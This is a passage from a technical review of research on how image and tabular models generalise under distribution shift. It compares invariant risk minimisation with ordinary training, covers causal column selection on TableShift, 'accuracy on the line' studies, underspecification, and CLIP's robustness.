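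On PACS alone, one of those published methods scored 87.8% against ERM's 85.5%, also with a ResNet-50. But it was among the fourteen methods in the equal comparison, and none of them beat ERM's overall average by more than a percentage point. A ranking taken from separate papers may therefore reflect the starting network and the tuning more than the training objective.

Pretraining also makes it unclear which environments are new. When the photographs in PACS are the hidden environment, the network has already been trained on many photographs from ImageNet. ERM scored 97.8% on the PACS photographs in the 2020 version of the study, compared with 78.0% on cartoons and 79.1% on sketches. The earlier training must help, though photographs may also be easier to classify. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) treats this as a leak of test information. Because PACS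 and VLCS are too small to train a network from scratch, the paper recommends starting from networks pretrained without labels. It also recommends testing each model in several new environments instead of one.

### Whether the benchmarks penalise shortcuts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that only Colored MNIST changes the relation between picture and label. Their other six datasets probably show covariate shift, and Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM has no advantage over ERM under that kind of shift. A tie between the two methods on those six is therefore roughly what the theory predicts.

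*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the new environment contains kinds of picture that were absent from training, from correlation shift, where a feature's link with the label changes, as colour's does in Colored MNIST. Most earlier research on unfamiliar environments used datasets dominated by diversity shift. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles and colleagues also compared methods separately for different kinds of shift, since an average over all of them can hide the benefit of a method that helps with only one.

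Even when a cue becomes less reliable, models that use it may still score higher on a benchmark than models that don't. If colour is right 78% of the time in a new environment for the coloured digits, the colour model scores seven points lower than in familiar environments but still beats the shape model by three. It falls behind only when colour is right less than 75% of the time. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about causal predictors in general.

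*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) tests the benchmarks themselves. It calls a dataset misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data, including spurious ones, and still do well after the shift. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature. When those conditions hold, the benchmark does not show the well-known pattern that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy after the shift.

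In the digits example, when colour predicts the label correctly 78% of the time, the model that scores higher on familiar data also scores higher on new data. When the link between colour and label is reversed, the model that scored 85% on familiar data falls to 10%, while the model that scored 75% stays at 75%. So if models with higher familiar scores also tend to have higher new scores on a dataset, its shift probably doesn't penalise shortcuts.

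Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show the pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS. If the audit's findings are correct, ERM's good results on those datasets are weak evidence of how it performs under the shifts IRM was built for. The same is true of any causal method's success on them, including the gains its inventors report on DomainBed. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that may break old correlations.

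However, this pattern is an imperfect test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits with some wrong labels, then tested them on correctly labelled digits where colour was less informative. When few training labels were wrong, models that did better on familiar data also did better on the new data, but when many were wrong, those models did worse on the new data. The positive relation remained if training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. The pattern can therefore depend on label quality and training length as well as on the shift.

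The audit may also weaken the case for deeper methods. If researchers collect pictures from many real sources and hardly ever find a harmful reversal, perhaps such reversals are rare and ERM is good enough for most purposes. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages conceal the failures. Suppose model A scores 80% on familiar data and model B scores 90%. In a new hospital, 70% of cases are ordinary, and A gets 75% of them right while B gets 88%. In the other 30%, a cue misleads the models, and A scores 60% while B scores 45%. B is still ahead overall, by 75.1% to 70.5%, although it is worse for almost a third of the patients.

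To find such groups, the researchers trained thousands of models in one setting and applied them to another. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains that they looked for examples that the models scoring best on familiar data got wrong, and set aside those that were simply hard to classify. In widely used benchmarks, they found groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, where higher accuracy on familiar data predicted lower accuracy after the shift. A search through many possible groups will turn up some by chance. The researchers report that their groups are semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but testing whether new pictures of the same kind cause the same failures would be a stronger check.

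This weakens the defence of ERM, since harmful cues may be common within datasets that look harmless on average. It also weakens the claim that those datasets cannot test robustness to spurious correlations. Researchers could rerun IRM and competing methods on the groups already identified to see whether they outperform ERM there.

### Results where the cue does fail

On datasets that do penalise a shortcut, ERM can be beaten by a wide margin, but most alternatives still do poorly. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods on Waterbirds, coloured digits and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, in an easier setting where each method also sees a few unlabelled pictures from the new environment. Most existing methods still did poorly, and some did worse than ERM. Several of them match the overall distribution of features across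 environments, which can line up the backgrounds instead of the birds. The paper's own method, which does not rely on this matching, improved on ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on the digits. Those are large gains, but they come from the paper that proposes the method.

The advantage over ERM can also shrink as the amount of training data grows. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared IRM and ERM on a version of the coloured digits at two training set sizes.

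| Training pictures | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Model trained on grey pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| 2,000 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

The grey-picture model reaches 93%, so shape predicts the label much better here than in the original design, and ERM is likely to learn it given enough examples. The result is little evidence about problems where the false cue is stronger than the true one.

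The same paper gives another explanation for why invariance methods help so little on DomainBed. In Waterbirds or Colored MNIST, the false cue is simple and varies strongly between environments, which makes it easy to isolate. DomainBed's shifts are subtle and spread over many features, so a method may not be able to tell which features to drop. This matters for the dispute because IRM's weak results count against it if it cannot find the benchmark's shortcuts, but are uninformative if the benchmark does not penalise shortcuts. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) adds that under extreme shifts nearly every predictive feature becomes misleading, and hardly any method could learn a useful one. Invariance methods would then help only when a shift is large enough to penalise shortcuts but small enough for a method to learn useful features.

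Some causal methods reportedly succeed in that range. In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) separate causal graphs where ERM already finds features that work everywhere from those where it does not. For the second group they propose a new penalty, and they report that it beats other leading methods on both average and worst-environment accuracy, in semi-synthetic and real data. One such penalty is unlikely to work on every dataset because, as Wang and Veitch observe, invariance methods generally contradict one another.

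Broader data can also help on these problems if it includes the right environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new environment, accuracy on the reversed digits stayed far below accuracy elsewhere. Most of that gap closed when colour matched only 20% of the time. This is probably because the first addition leaves colour matching the label in 80% of the pooled training pictures, still more than the 75% for shape, while the second lowers it to 63%, so ERM does better by using shape.

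## Tests on records about people, where causes are partly known

When the data is a table about people rather than a photograph, experts can judge which columns influence the answer. Researchers can then restrict a model to those columns and test whether it predicts more accurately in a new place.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports this test on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark in which models are trained on one group of people and tested on another. In the income task, for example, a model is trained to predict which employed adults earn more than $56,000 using data from most of the United States, then tested on data from New England.

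### Sorting the columns

Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns using published research and, for the intensive-care data, a doctor's advice. They called a column causal only if it almost certainly influences the answer and it is hard to argue that the answer influences the column. The arguably causal set adds columns where influence may run both ways, or is plausible but uncertain. They called a column anti-causal if the answer almost certainly influences it.

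The diabetes task uses 1.4 million records from a US health survey. The model is trained on white respondents to predict who has a diabetes diagnosis, then tested on respondents of other races.

| Group | Columns in the diabetes task |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | education, sex, marital status, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes |
| Arguably causal (13 more) | body mass index, income, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and others |
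| Anti-causal (6) | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, cholesterol testing, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
| Other (2) | state, year |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight, so body mass index is only arguably causal. Health insurance counts as anti-causal because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to buy insurance.

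For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model. These included boosted decision trees (long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before), several neural networks, Group DRO, methods that match features across environments, and causal methods such as IRM and risk extrapolation. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each kind and kept the version that did best on unused records from the familiar group. In total, they trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

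### What happened when models lost the non-causal columns

In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were the most accurate on both familiar and new groups, within the margins of error. Models that used the arguably causal columns also did at least as well in every task as those that used the causal columns. Using the causal columns also didn't make accuracy more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the familiar group to the new one with all columns than with causal columns. The drop was smaller with causal columns only for hospital deaths, because those models gave the most common answer.

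Five tasks had anti-causal columns. Models that used only these columns did no better on familiar people than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on new people. But adding these columns to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy on new people in all five tasks. A column that predicts poorly by itself can therefore still improve predictions when combined with others.

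Reddy and colleagues later used the same sorting and reported average accuracies over several TableShift tasks, with settings drawn at random instead of tuned.

| Method | Familiar: causal (%) | Familiar: arguably causal (%) | Familiar: all (%) | New: causal (%) | New: arguably causal (%) | New: all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
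| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 54.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Boosted trees scored 6.8 points higher on new groups with the arguably causal columns than with only the causal ones, and adding all the other columns gained only another 0.3 points. Three of the other methods did slightly worse on new groups with all columns than with the arguably causal ones. These results are strong evidence against keeping only the columns that are certainly causal, but much weaker evidence that clearly non-causal columns help.

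Accuracy is also a crude measure for some of these tasks. In the diabetes task, a tuned neural network using all the columns scored 87.7% on white respondents and 83.2% on the others. IRM averaged 42.5% and 43.5% over five runs, with standard deviations of more than 30 points. Those figures are exactly what would result if two runs predicted no diabetes for everyone and three predicted diabetes for everyone. If so, always predicting no diabetes scores 87.3% and 82.6%, and the neural network beat that by about half a point. Nastl and Hardt repeated their comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the diagnosis, and their findings held.

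### IRM, risk extrapolation and automatic searches for causes

Eight of the tasks had at least two usable training environments, which IRM and risk extrapolation need. No causal method improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal columns in any of these tasks. IRM's results were indistinguishable from those of models trained on the causal or arguably causal columns in three tasks, and risk extrapolation's were in four. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found a causal representation similar to their own selection of columns, but also that the methods may simply have predicted poorly.

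The penalty weights ranged from 0.1 to 100,000, so they were not all too small, as they may have been in the recent repeat of Colored MNIST. But Nastl and Hardt chose among them by accuracy on people like those in the training data. As in DomainBed, this favours models that keep any shortcut that works in training.

We can learn even less about invariance from the collapsed diabetes runs. All the training records in that task come from white respondents, so it is unclear which environments IRM could have compared. Its tuned results for food stamps, income and unemployment were identical across runs, which suggests that it made constant predictions there too. We can fairly conclude that IRM is hard to use on such tables, but not that a successfully trained invariant model would do equally badly.

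Automatic searches for causes did little better. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. They also tried two older algorithms, PC and FCI, which infer a causal graph by testing which columns remain related once others are held fixed. PC found causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. For diabetes, both returned only high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt consider an effect of diabetes. None of the selections outperformed the arguably causal columns.

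### Disputes over what the test shows

Nastl and Hardt accept that, in theory, the causal rule has the lowest worst-case error under arbitrarily large changes to the columns if the table contains every direct cause and the mechanism behind the answer stays the same. But they argue that real tables seldom meet these conditions, and that advocates of causal methods must now produce real datasets on which their methods win. They add that social scientists would not be surprised, because causes often have different effects in different places. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California.

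An advocate of causal methods could reply that the shifts were too mild. Nastl and Hardt's simulations support this. Causal columns gave better predictions only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal columns. Similarly, the gauge in the two-variable example had to become very unreliable before the invariant rule was better. Respondents of different races in the same US survey answer the same questions, and most have access to similar medical tests. In a country where few people have their blood pressure taken, a missing diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean something different. TableShift does not test a change like that, so a good result on it offers little reassurance to someone who expects such a change.

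The tables also omit important causes. The diabetes table has no column for family history, and its four causal columns include neither weight nor diet. Dropping body mass index because diabetes may also affect it removes a real cause along with the feedback. That loss probably explains much of the gain from adding the arguably causal columns. This is a defense of the theory behind restricting a model to known causes, but not of the practice, because records about people usually lack some causes.

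Some of the expert judgements are probably also wrong. Nastl and Hardt removed causal columns one at a time, added columns to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the columns in each of 14 tasks. These checks required training about 460,000 more models. Nothing in them suggests that one misplaced column determined the result. Several mistakes at once could still matter, and 500 subsets are a tiny share of the 33 million possible for diabetes.

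The only exception in these checks was the task of predicting whether school pupils answer questions correctly in an online learning tool. Removing the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools. The mix of skills differs a great deal between schools, but the skill is clearly a cause of whether a pupil succeeds, so knowing the causal graph would not have suggested removing it.

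A more basic objection is that the main experiment compares sets of columns, but causal modelling can involve much more than deleting non-causal columns. For example, an analyst who knows what differs between two places may keep a symptom whose link to the disease has not changed. The tests of IRM and causal discovery only partly address this objection, because those methods had to infer the causal structure from the data.

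Nastl and Hardt themselves point to a medical task where causal knowledge might help. Among hospital patients with pneumonia, those with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records could wrongly classify asthmatics as safe to treat at home. The broad survey tables that Nastl and Hardt used contain few examples in which acting on a prediction would remove the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

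### How a non-causal column can help in a new place

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of non-causal columns to hidden confounding. In the example of rents in Manhattan and Pittsburgh, the hidden confounder could be local wealth, which is not recorded. A model given only the number of bedrooms predicts about $2,060 everywhere.

Suppose the table also lists the price of a cup of coffee, which reflects local wealth and is $6 in Manhattan and $3 in Pittsburgh. A model that fits a straight line through the two cities adds $675 to its predicted rent for each extra dollar in the coffee price. In a third city, where coffee costs $4, it predicts a rent of $1,725. If a one-bedroom flat there actually rents for $1,600, the error falls from about $460 to $125, even though the training data included no records from that city.

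With the coffee column, most of the change between cities appears in the inputs, and the relation between inputs and rent varies less between them. Adding the coffee price turns part of a concept shift into a covariate shift, which ordinary training handles much better. Reddy and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of information. A column that reflects the hidden cause increases the shift in the inputs and reduces the shift in the relation between inputs and answer.

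A hidden cause can do more damage than adding a constant error. In one simulation by Reddy and colleagues, each unit of a recorded cause X raises Y by 1, while each unit of a hidden cause U raises X by 0.3 and lowers Y by 2. U averages −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. If U and the noise in X each have variance 1 within an environment, the best-fitting line of Y against X has a slope of 0.45 within each environment but −1.07 in the pooled data. A model that uses only X and is fitted to the pooled data therefore gets the direction of X's effect wrong. They saw similar behaviour from IRM, risk extrapolation and Group DRO. Adding up to 20 columns that each weakly reflected U reduced the error in new environments.

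Some real columns in Nastl and Hardt's tests may work like the price of coffee. In the income task, removing the column for employer-provided health insurance significantly reduced accuracy on the new region. They see no direct causal link between such insurance and income, but it is probably related to the kind of job a person has. In the sepsis task, removing the hospital column had the same effect, perhaps because hospitals serve patients with different risks.

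The formal argument is weaker than these examples. In their May 2025 preprint, Reddy and colleagues claim to prove that, under hidden confounding, a model should rely on what its features reveal about the answer within each environment. The proof combines two inequalities, but a standard identity of information theory implies that both can hold only if both are equalities, so the proof covers only a special case. The simpler argument about stand-ins for a missing cause does not depend on this proof.

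### How often the relation itself changes

Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure concept shift directly in eight TableShift tasks. They found it in all eight, and in most it was far larger than the covariate shift. But they measured how much information the environment adds about a yes-or-no answer. That amount cannot exceed one bit, yet seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. Diabetes also has the highest concept shift of the eight by their measure, but the second lowest by a different measure that Nastl and Hardt report. Reddy and colleagues' estimates are therefore too unreliable to show how common concept shift is.

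The better evidence is the finding in *Language for Distribution Shifts* that concept shift was the main cause of 80% of significant falls in performance. The paper measures how much of the lost performance each kind of shift explains, which is what an engineer needs to know. The 80% figure leaves out moves to a new place where performance held up, so it does not mean that 80% of all moves involve a harmful concept shift.

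This finding doesn't fit well with Nastl and Hardt's suggestion for why using all columns works best. They observe that if each group is a reweighted version of the other, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. That holds when the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift. Where the relation between inputs and outcome changes, hidden causes seem a more likely explanation.

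If most harmful shifts in tables come from a missing cause, limiting the model to known causes will rarely be enough, because the missing cause still varies. Reddy and colleagues cite an empirical study in which Liu and co-workers recommend collecting extra columns that make the relation between inputs and outcome more stable. Adding columns is a patch, but choosing them takes some causal thinking.

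### When the stand-in breaks

The model would predict poorly from the price of coffee in a city that taxed coffee heavily. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study when to trust a stand-in like this. In their example, Y is the sum of a hidden cause C1, a recorded cause C2 and noise. Another column, X, is C1 minus C2 plus noise. The causes and noise terms are independent, each with variance 1.

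The best rule using only C2 predicts C2 itself, and the best rule using both columns predicts 1.5 × C2 + 0.5 × X. Both rules were learned under the original conditions. The table gives their mean squared errors after various changes.

| What changes in the new place | C2 only | C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 |
| The hidden cause C1 rises by 4 on average | 18 | 5.5 |
| X becomes noisier, with extra variance of 16 | 2 | 5.5 |
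| X reads 4 too high | 2 | 5.5 |

The non-causal column is most valuable when the hidden cause shifts and does harm when something interferes with the column itself, so neither choice of columns is best in every row. Searching for an invariant set does not help with the hidden cause either. If C1 has a different average in each training environment, no subset of the recorded columns has a stable relation to Y. An invariance method may then fall back on a constant prediction, which is worse than using C2 alone. This may partly explain why invariant causal prediction found so few causes in Nastl and Hardt's tables.

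Zuo and Wang propose choosing the columns separately for each new place:

1. Fit a predictor for each candidate set of columns, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the inputs in each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Learn which summaries go with low error for which set of columns.
4. Compute the same summary from the unlabelled inputs in the new place, and use the set it points to.

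This detects when X becomes noisier, because the variance of X rises. But it cannot distinguish the second row of the table from the last. In both rows, X is 4 higher on average and the inputs are otherwise unchanged, although the better choice of columns differs. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the inputs is enough in such cases.

The method's reported errors were lower than those of fixed choices of columns in simulations and two applications, though the gains on census income data were small. It needs some training environments in which the stand-in has already failed. It automates the decision to drop an unreliable column but offers little protection against a kind of failure that never occurred in training. It is most useful to an engineer who has data from many past environments but no labels from the next one.

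### What a few labels from the new place add

In the last example, the two rules differ by 3.5 or more in mean squared error, so a few dozen labeled records would usually show which one to use, even though the inputs alone cannot. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out how many labels such a choice takes in linear regression.

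One example is predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom is known to differ between populations with different skin tones, so the analyst drops it. She does not know whether the other has shifted, so she can predict from the causes alone or from the causes plus the second symptom. If that symptom has not shifted, including it improves the prediction and the rule is still invariant. She uses causal knowledge to narrow the options to these two, then uses the new labels to choose between them.

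Leaving out constants, the number of labels needed is

log(number of candidates) / (difference in error between the candidates).

Choosing between two candidates takes about 14 labels when they differ by 0.05 and about 700 when they differ by 0.001, each multiplied by an unknown constant. Ordinary cross-validation may need far more, because the number it needs can grow with the square of one over the difference. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably do better than their rate. When the difference is too small to detect, though, picking the wrong candidate does very little harm.

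Their positive result requires plenty of data from the old setting and a limited shift in the inputs. Under those conditions, the number of new labels needed can depend only on the number of columns. Without the shortlist, it also grows as the target error shrinks. Large shifts in the underlying mechanisms tend to make the candidates differ more, so causal knowledge saves the most labels when the new setting differs greatly from the old one.

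This changes the baseline for a causal method. Without labels from the new place, the alternative is an old model that may fail there, but with a few hundred labels an engineer can also train a new model, which may do better than a cautious invariant rule. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariant methods often perform worse than ERM on realistic benchmarks: the available environments are usually not enough to identify which columns are invariant, and the invariant columns may predict poorly where the model will be used.

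## Studies of many models and broader training data

A model that beats another in a new setting may handle the shift better, or it may just be better everywhere. Comparing a few methods cannot show which is true. Researchers have therefore tested hundreds of models to learn how accurate a model usually is after a shift, given its accuracy on familiar data.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for this purpose. They worked in three steps:

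1. Train many kinds of model on the same data, varying the design, the settings, the length of training and the number of examples.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on familiar test data and on shifted test data.
3. Plot each model as a point, with familiar accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other.

For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The table shows how closely, as measured by R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

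| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a remake of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a remake of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, after pretraining on ImageNet | New camera sites | 66 | 0.881 |
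| Camera traps, no pretraining | New camera sites | 63 | 0.536 |

On several of these shifts, older techniques such as nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as deep networks when accuracy after the shift was plotted against accuracy on familiar data. Varying the training set from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 only moved models along that line. More data of the same kind therefore improved accuracy after the shift no more than any other change that gave the same gain on familiar data.

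### Why there might be a line

The lines are straight only after a rescaling called the probit, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce them. Two classes scatter around opposite centres in a space with many dimensions. The shift moves the centres closer together or further apart, changes the amount of scatter, and pushes the centres in a random direction. They prove that, for linear classifiers,

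probit(new accuracy) ≈ slope × probit(familiar accuracy).

If the centres move 30% closer and the scatter stays the same, the slope is 0.7. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data then gets about 81.5% after the shift, and one with 99% gets about 94.8%. The random push has little effect because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever the model relies on.

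The result depends on the push being random. If an adversary who knows the 90% model pushes the centres directly against its decision rule, by half a standard deviation of the scatter, the model's accuracy falls to about 65% instead of 81.5%. Reversing a cue that models rely on is more like this adversarial push. The theory gives no reason to expect an upward line in that case, and researchers disagree about whether the usual benchmarks contain such shifts.

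### Height above the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used the line as a baseline. They define a model's effective robustness as

ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(familiar accuracy of f),

where β gives the new accuracy that the line predicts. A positive ρ means that the model does better after the shift than ordinary models with the same familiar accuracy.

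Effective robustness can rise even when a model gets much worse. In the example with a slope of 0.7, if coin flips replace half the answers of the model that scores 99% and 94.8%, its scores fall to 74.5% and 72.4%. The line predicts 67.8% accuracy on the shifted data for a model with 74.5% familiar accuracy, so effective robustness has risen by nearly five points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data, which here is about −22 points. A useful repair should raise both measures.

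"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these, 86 came from methods intended to improve robustness. Many were more robust to artificial changes such as blur and noise, but this was a poor predictor of robustness to unmodified pictures from a new source. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a network.

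Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, raised average effective robustness by 6.7 points on one set of neighbouring video frames and 4.9 on another. But average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary networks were more accurate on both sets on average.

Only larger and more varied training data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were mostly small. One network trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection fell slightly below the line. Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Extra data raised effective robustness there by up to 29.1 points, but one adversarially trained model also gained 22.7 points, and a combination of data augmentation methods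 added 11.2.

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real data would probably require new algorithms. Their survey is mainly evidence against the patches that engineers had tried by 2020. It is weak evidence about deeper methods because it included no domain generalisation methods such as IRM, and no ImageNet models trained with distributionally robust optimisation were available.

### Where the line breaks or slopes down

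The clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on images from a new one. Neither averaging each kind of model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed this spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it. The linear trend also weakened sharply when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures (R² of 0.44), but it was largely restored when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures (0.93).

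On the same tumour images, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* found a negative correlation between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one. The researchers froze the features of ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For almost every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. When the researchers plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the negative correlation disappeared. The models instead formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals and very different accuracy at the new one.

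Earlier surveys may have missed downward slopes because they compared many architectures, which often behave alike, and rarely looked at how a single network changed during training. The same paper found inverse relations to some extent in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. In such cases, an engineer who stops training when accuracy on familiar data peaks would choose the wrong model. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, memorised wrong labels produced a downward slope on satellite images, as they had on coloured digits.

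The line is useful for predicting accuracy under some shifts, but engineers can only check whether it holds by testing on shifted data. Even where it holds, it shows only that accuracy on familiar data and robustness rose together in the models people chose to train, not that the first causes the second.

### Equal scores from the same recipe

Camelyon17 is an example of underspecification, which means that one training recipe can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but differ in ways that matter elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained models repeatedly from one recipe. The models had practically equal test scores but behaved differently under stress tests, which use conditions unlike those in training. Changing only the random seed, which sets details such as a network's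 starting weights, can cause such differences.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad) illustrates the cause with pictures made of four tiles. One tile shows a handwritten 0 or 1, another a car or a truck, another a pullover or a coat, and the last a 0 or 1 from a photograph. In training, all four tiles indicate the same answer, so a model can use any of them. A network trained by ERM scored about 99% when only the handwritten digit indicated the answer at test time, and about 50% when only one of the other tiles did. It had learned to use a few pixels of the easiest tile. As with the stars and moons, testing on pictures like those in training could not have revealed this.

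This makes it unreliable to check a repair only on familiar data. Suppose engineers repair the tumour classifier, retrain it, and find that it still scores 95% at the familiar hospitals. Models with that score ranged from useless to excellent at the new hospital, so the score is almost no evidence that the repair worked. Even if the repaired model does better at the new hospital, the improvement may come from the random seed used in retraining. The engineers would have to train both versions several times with different seeds and compare the ranges of scores, ideally at more than one new hospital. A deeper method needs the same test, because a low invariance penalty on familiar data doesn't show that a model will work at a new hospital either.

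Teney and colleagues propose training a set of models that rely on different features, then choosing or combining the best ones. This finds useful features that ERM ignores, but the choice still requires labelled data from the new setting or knowledge of the task.

### CLIP and the case for broad data

The most important result supporting the view that broad data is enough came from CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. It can then classify a picture without further training by picking the class name that fits best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

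Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts. Years of work on training algorithms had not produced a comparable improvement. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about 6.

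Fitting a new last layer to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures removed most of this effective robustness. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy after the shifts fell slightly, with a 4.7-point drop on renditions. The adapted model ended up near the line because almost none of its gain on ImageNet carried over to the new settings. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared openly available versions of CLIP and found a milder effect, with robustness lower after fine-tuning on ImageNet but still significant.

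CLIP may be above the line partly because zero-shot CLIP hasn't learned the patterns specific to ImageNet that help ImageNet classifiers on the original test. Miller and colleagues saw something similar when they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 pictures. These models had not trained on CIFAR-10, and their accuracies on the original and remade CIFAR-10 tests were closer together than those of models that had. There was still a gap, probably because the remade test is harder for current methods.

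### Tracing the cause

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its use of language, its training objective and the way it classified pictures. A plot of public models cannot show which of these differences mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

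| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training pictures | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions in training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet pictures | Roughly the same line |
| Wording of the class descriptions | More than a hundred variations, some with random words | No gain beyond what mixing in random guesses would give |
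| Contrastive objective, which pulls matching examples together | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet pictures alone | Little or no effective robustness |
| Choice of training pictures | Training on photographs from Flickr instead of ImageNet | Clearly higher effective robustness |

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They also tried starting with the trained text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

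They then trained a network on nearly 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions. To turn it into a classifier, they used about 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one class, and discarded the rest of the text. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under the shifts. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Language therefore seems to help mainly by making it easy to collect varied pictures, since nobody has to label them.

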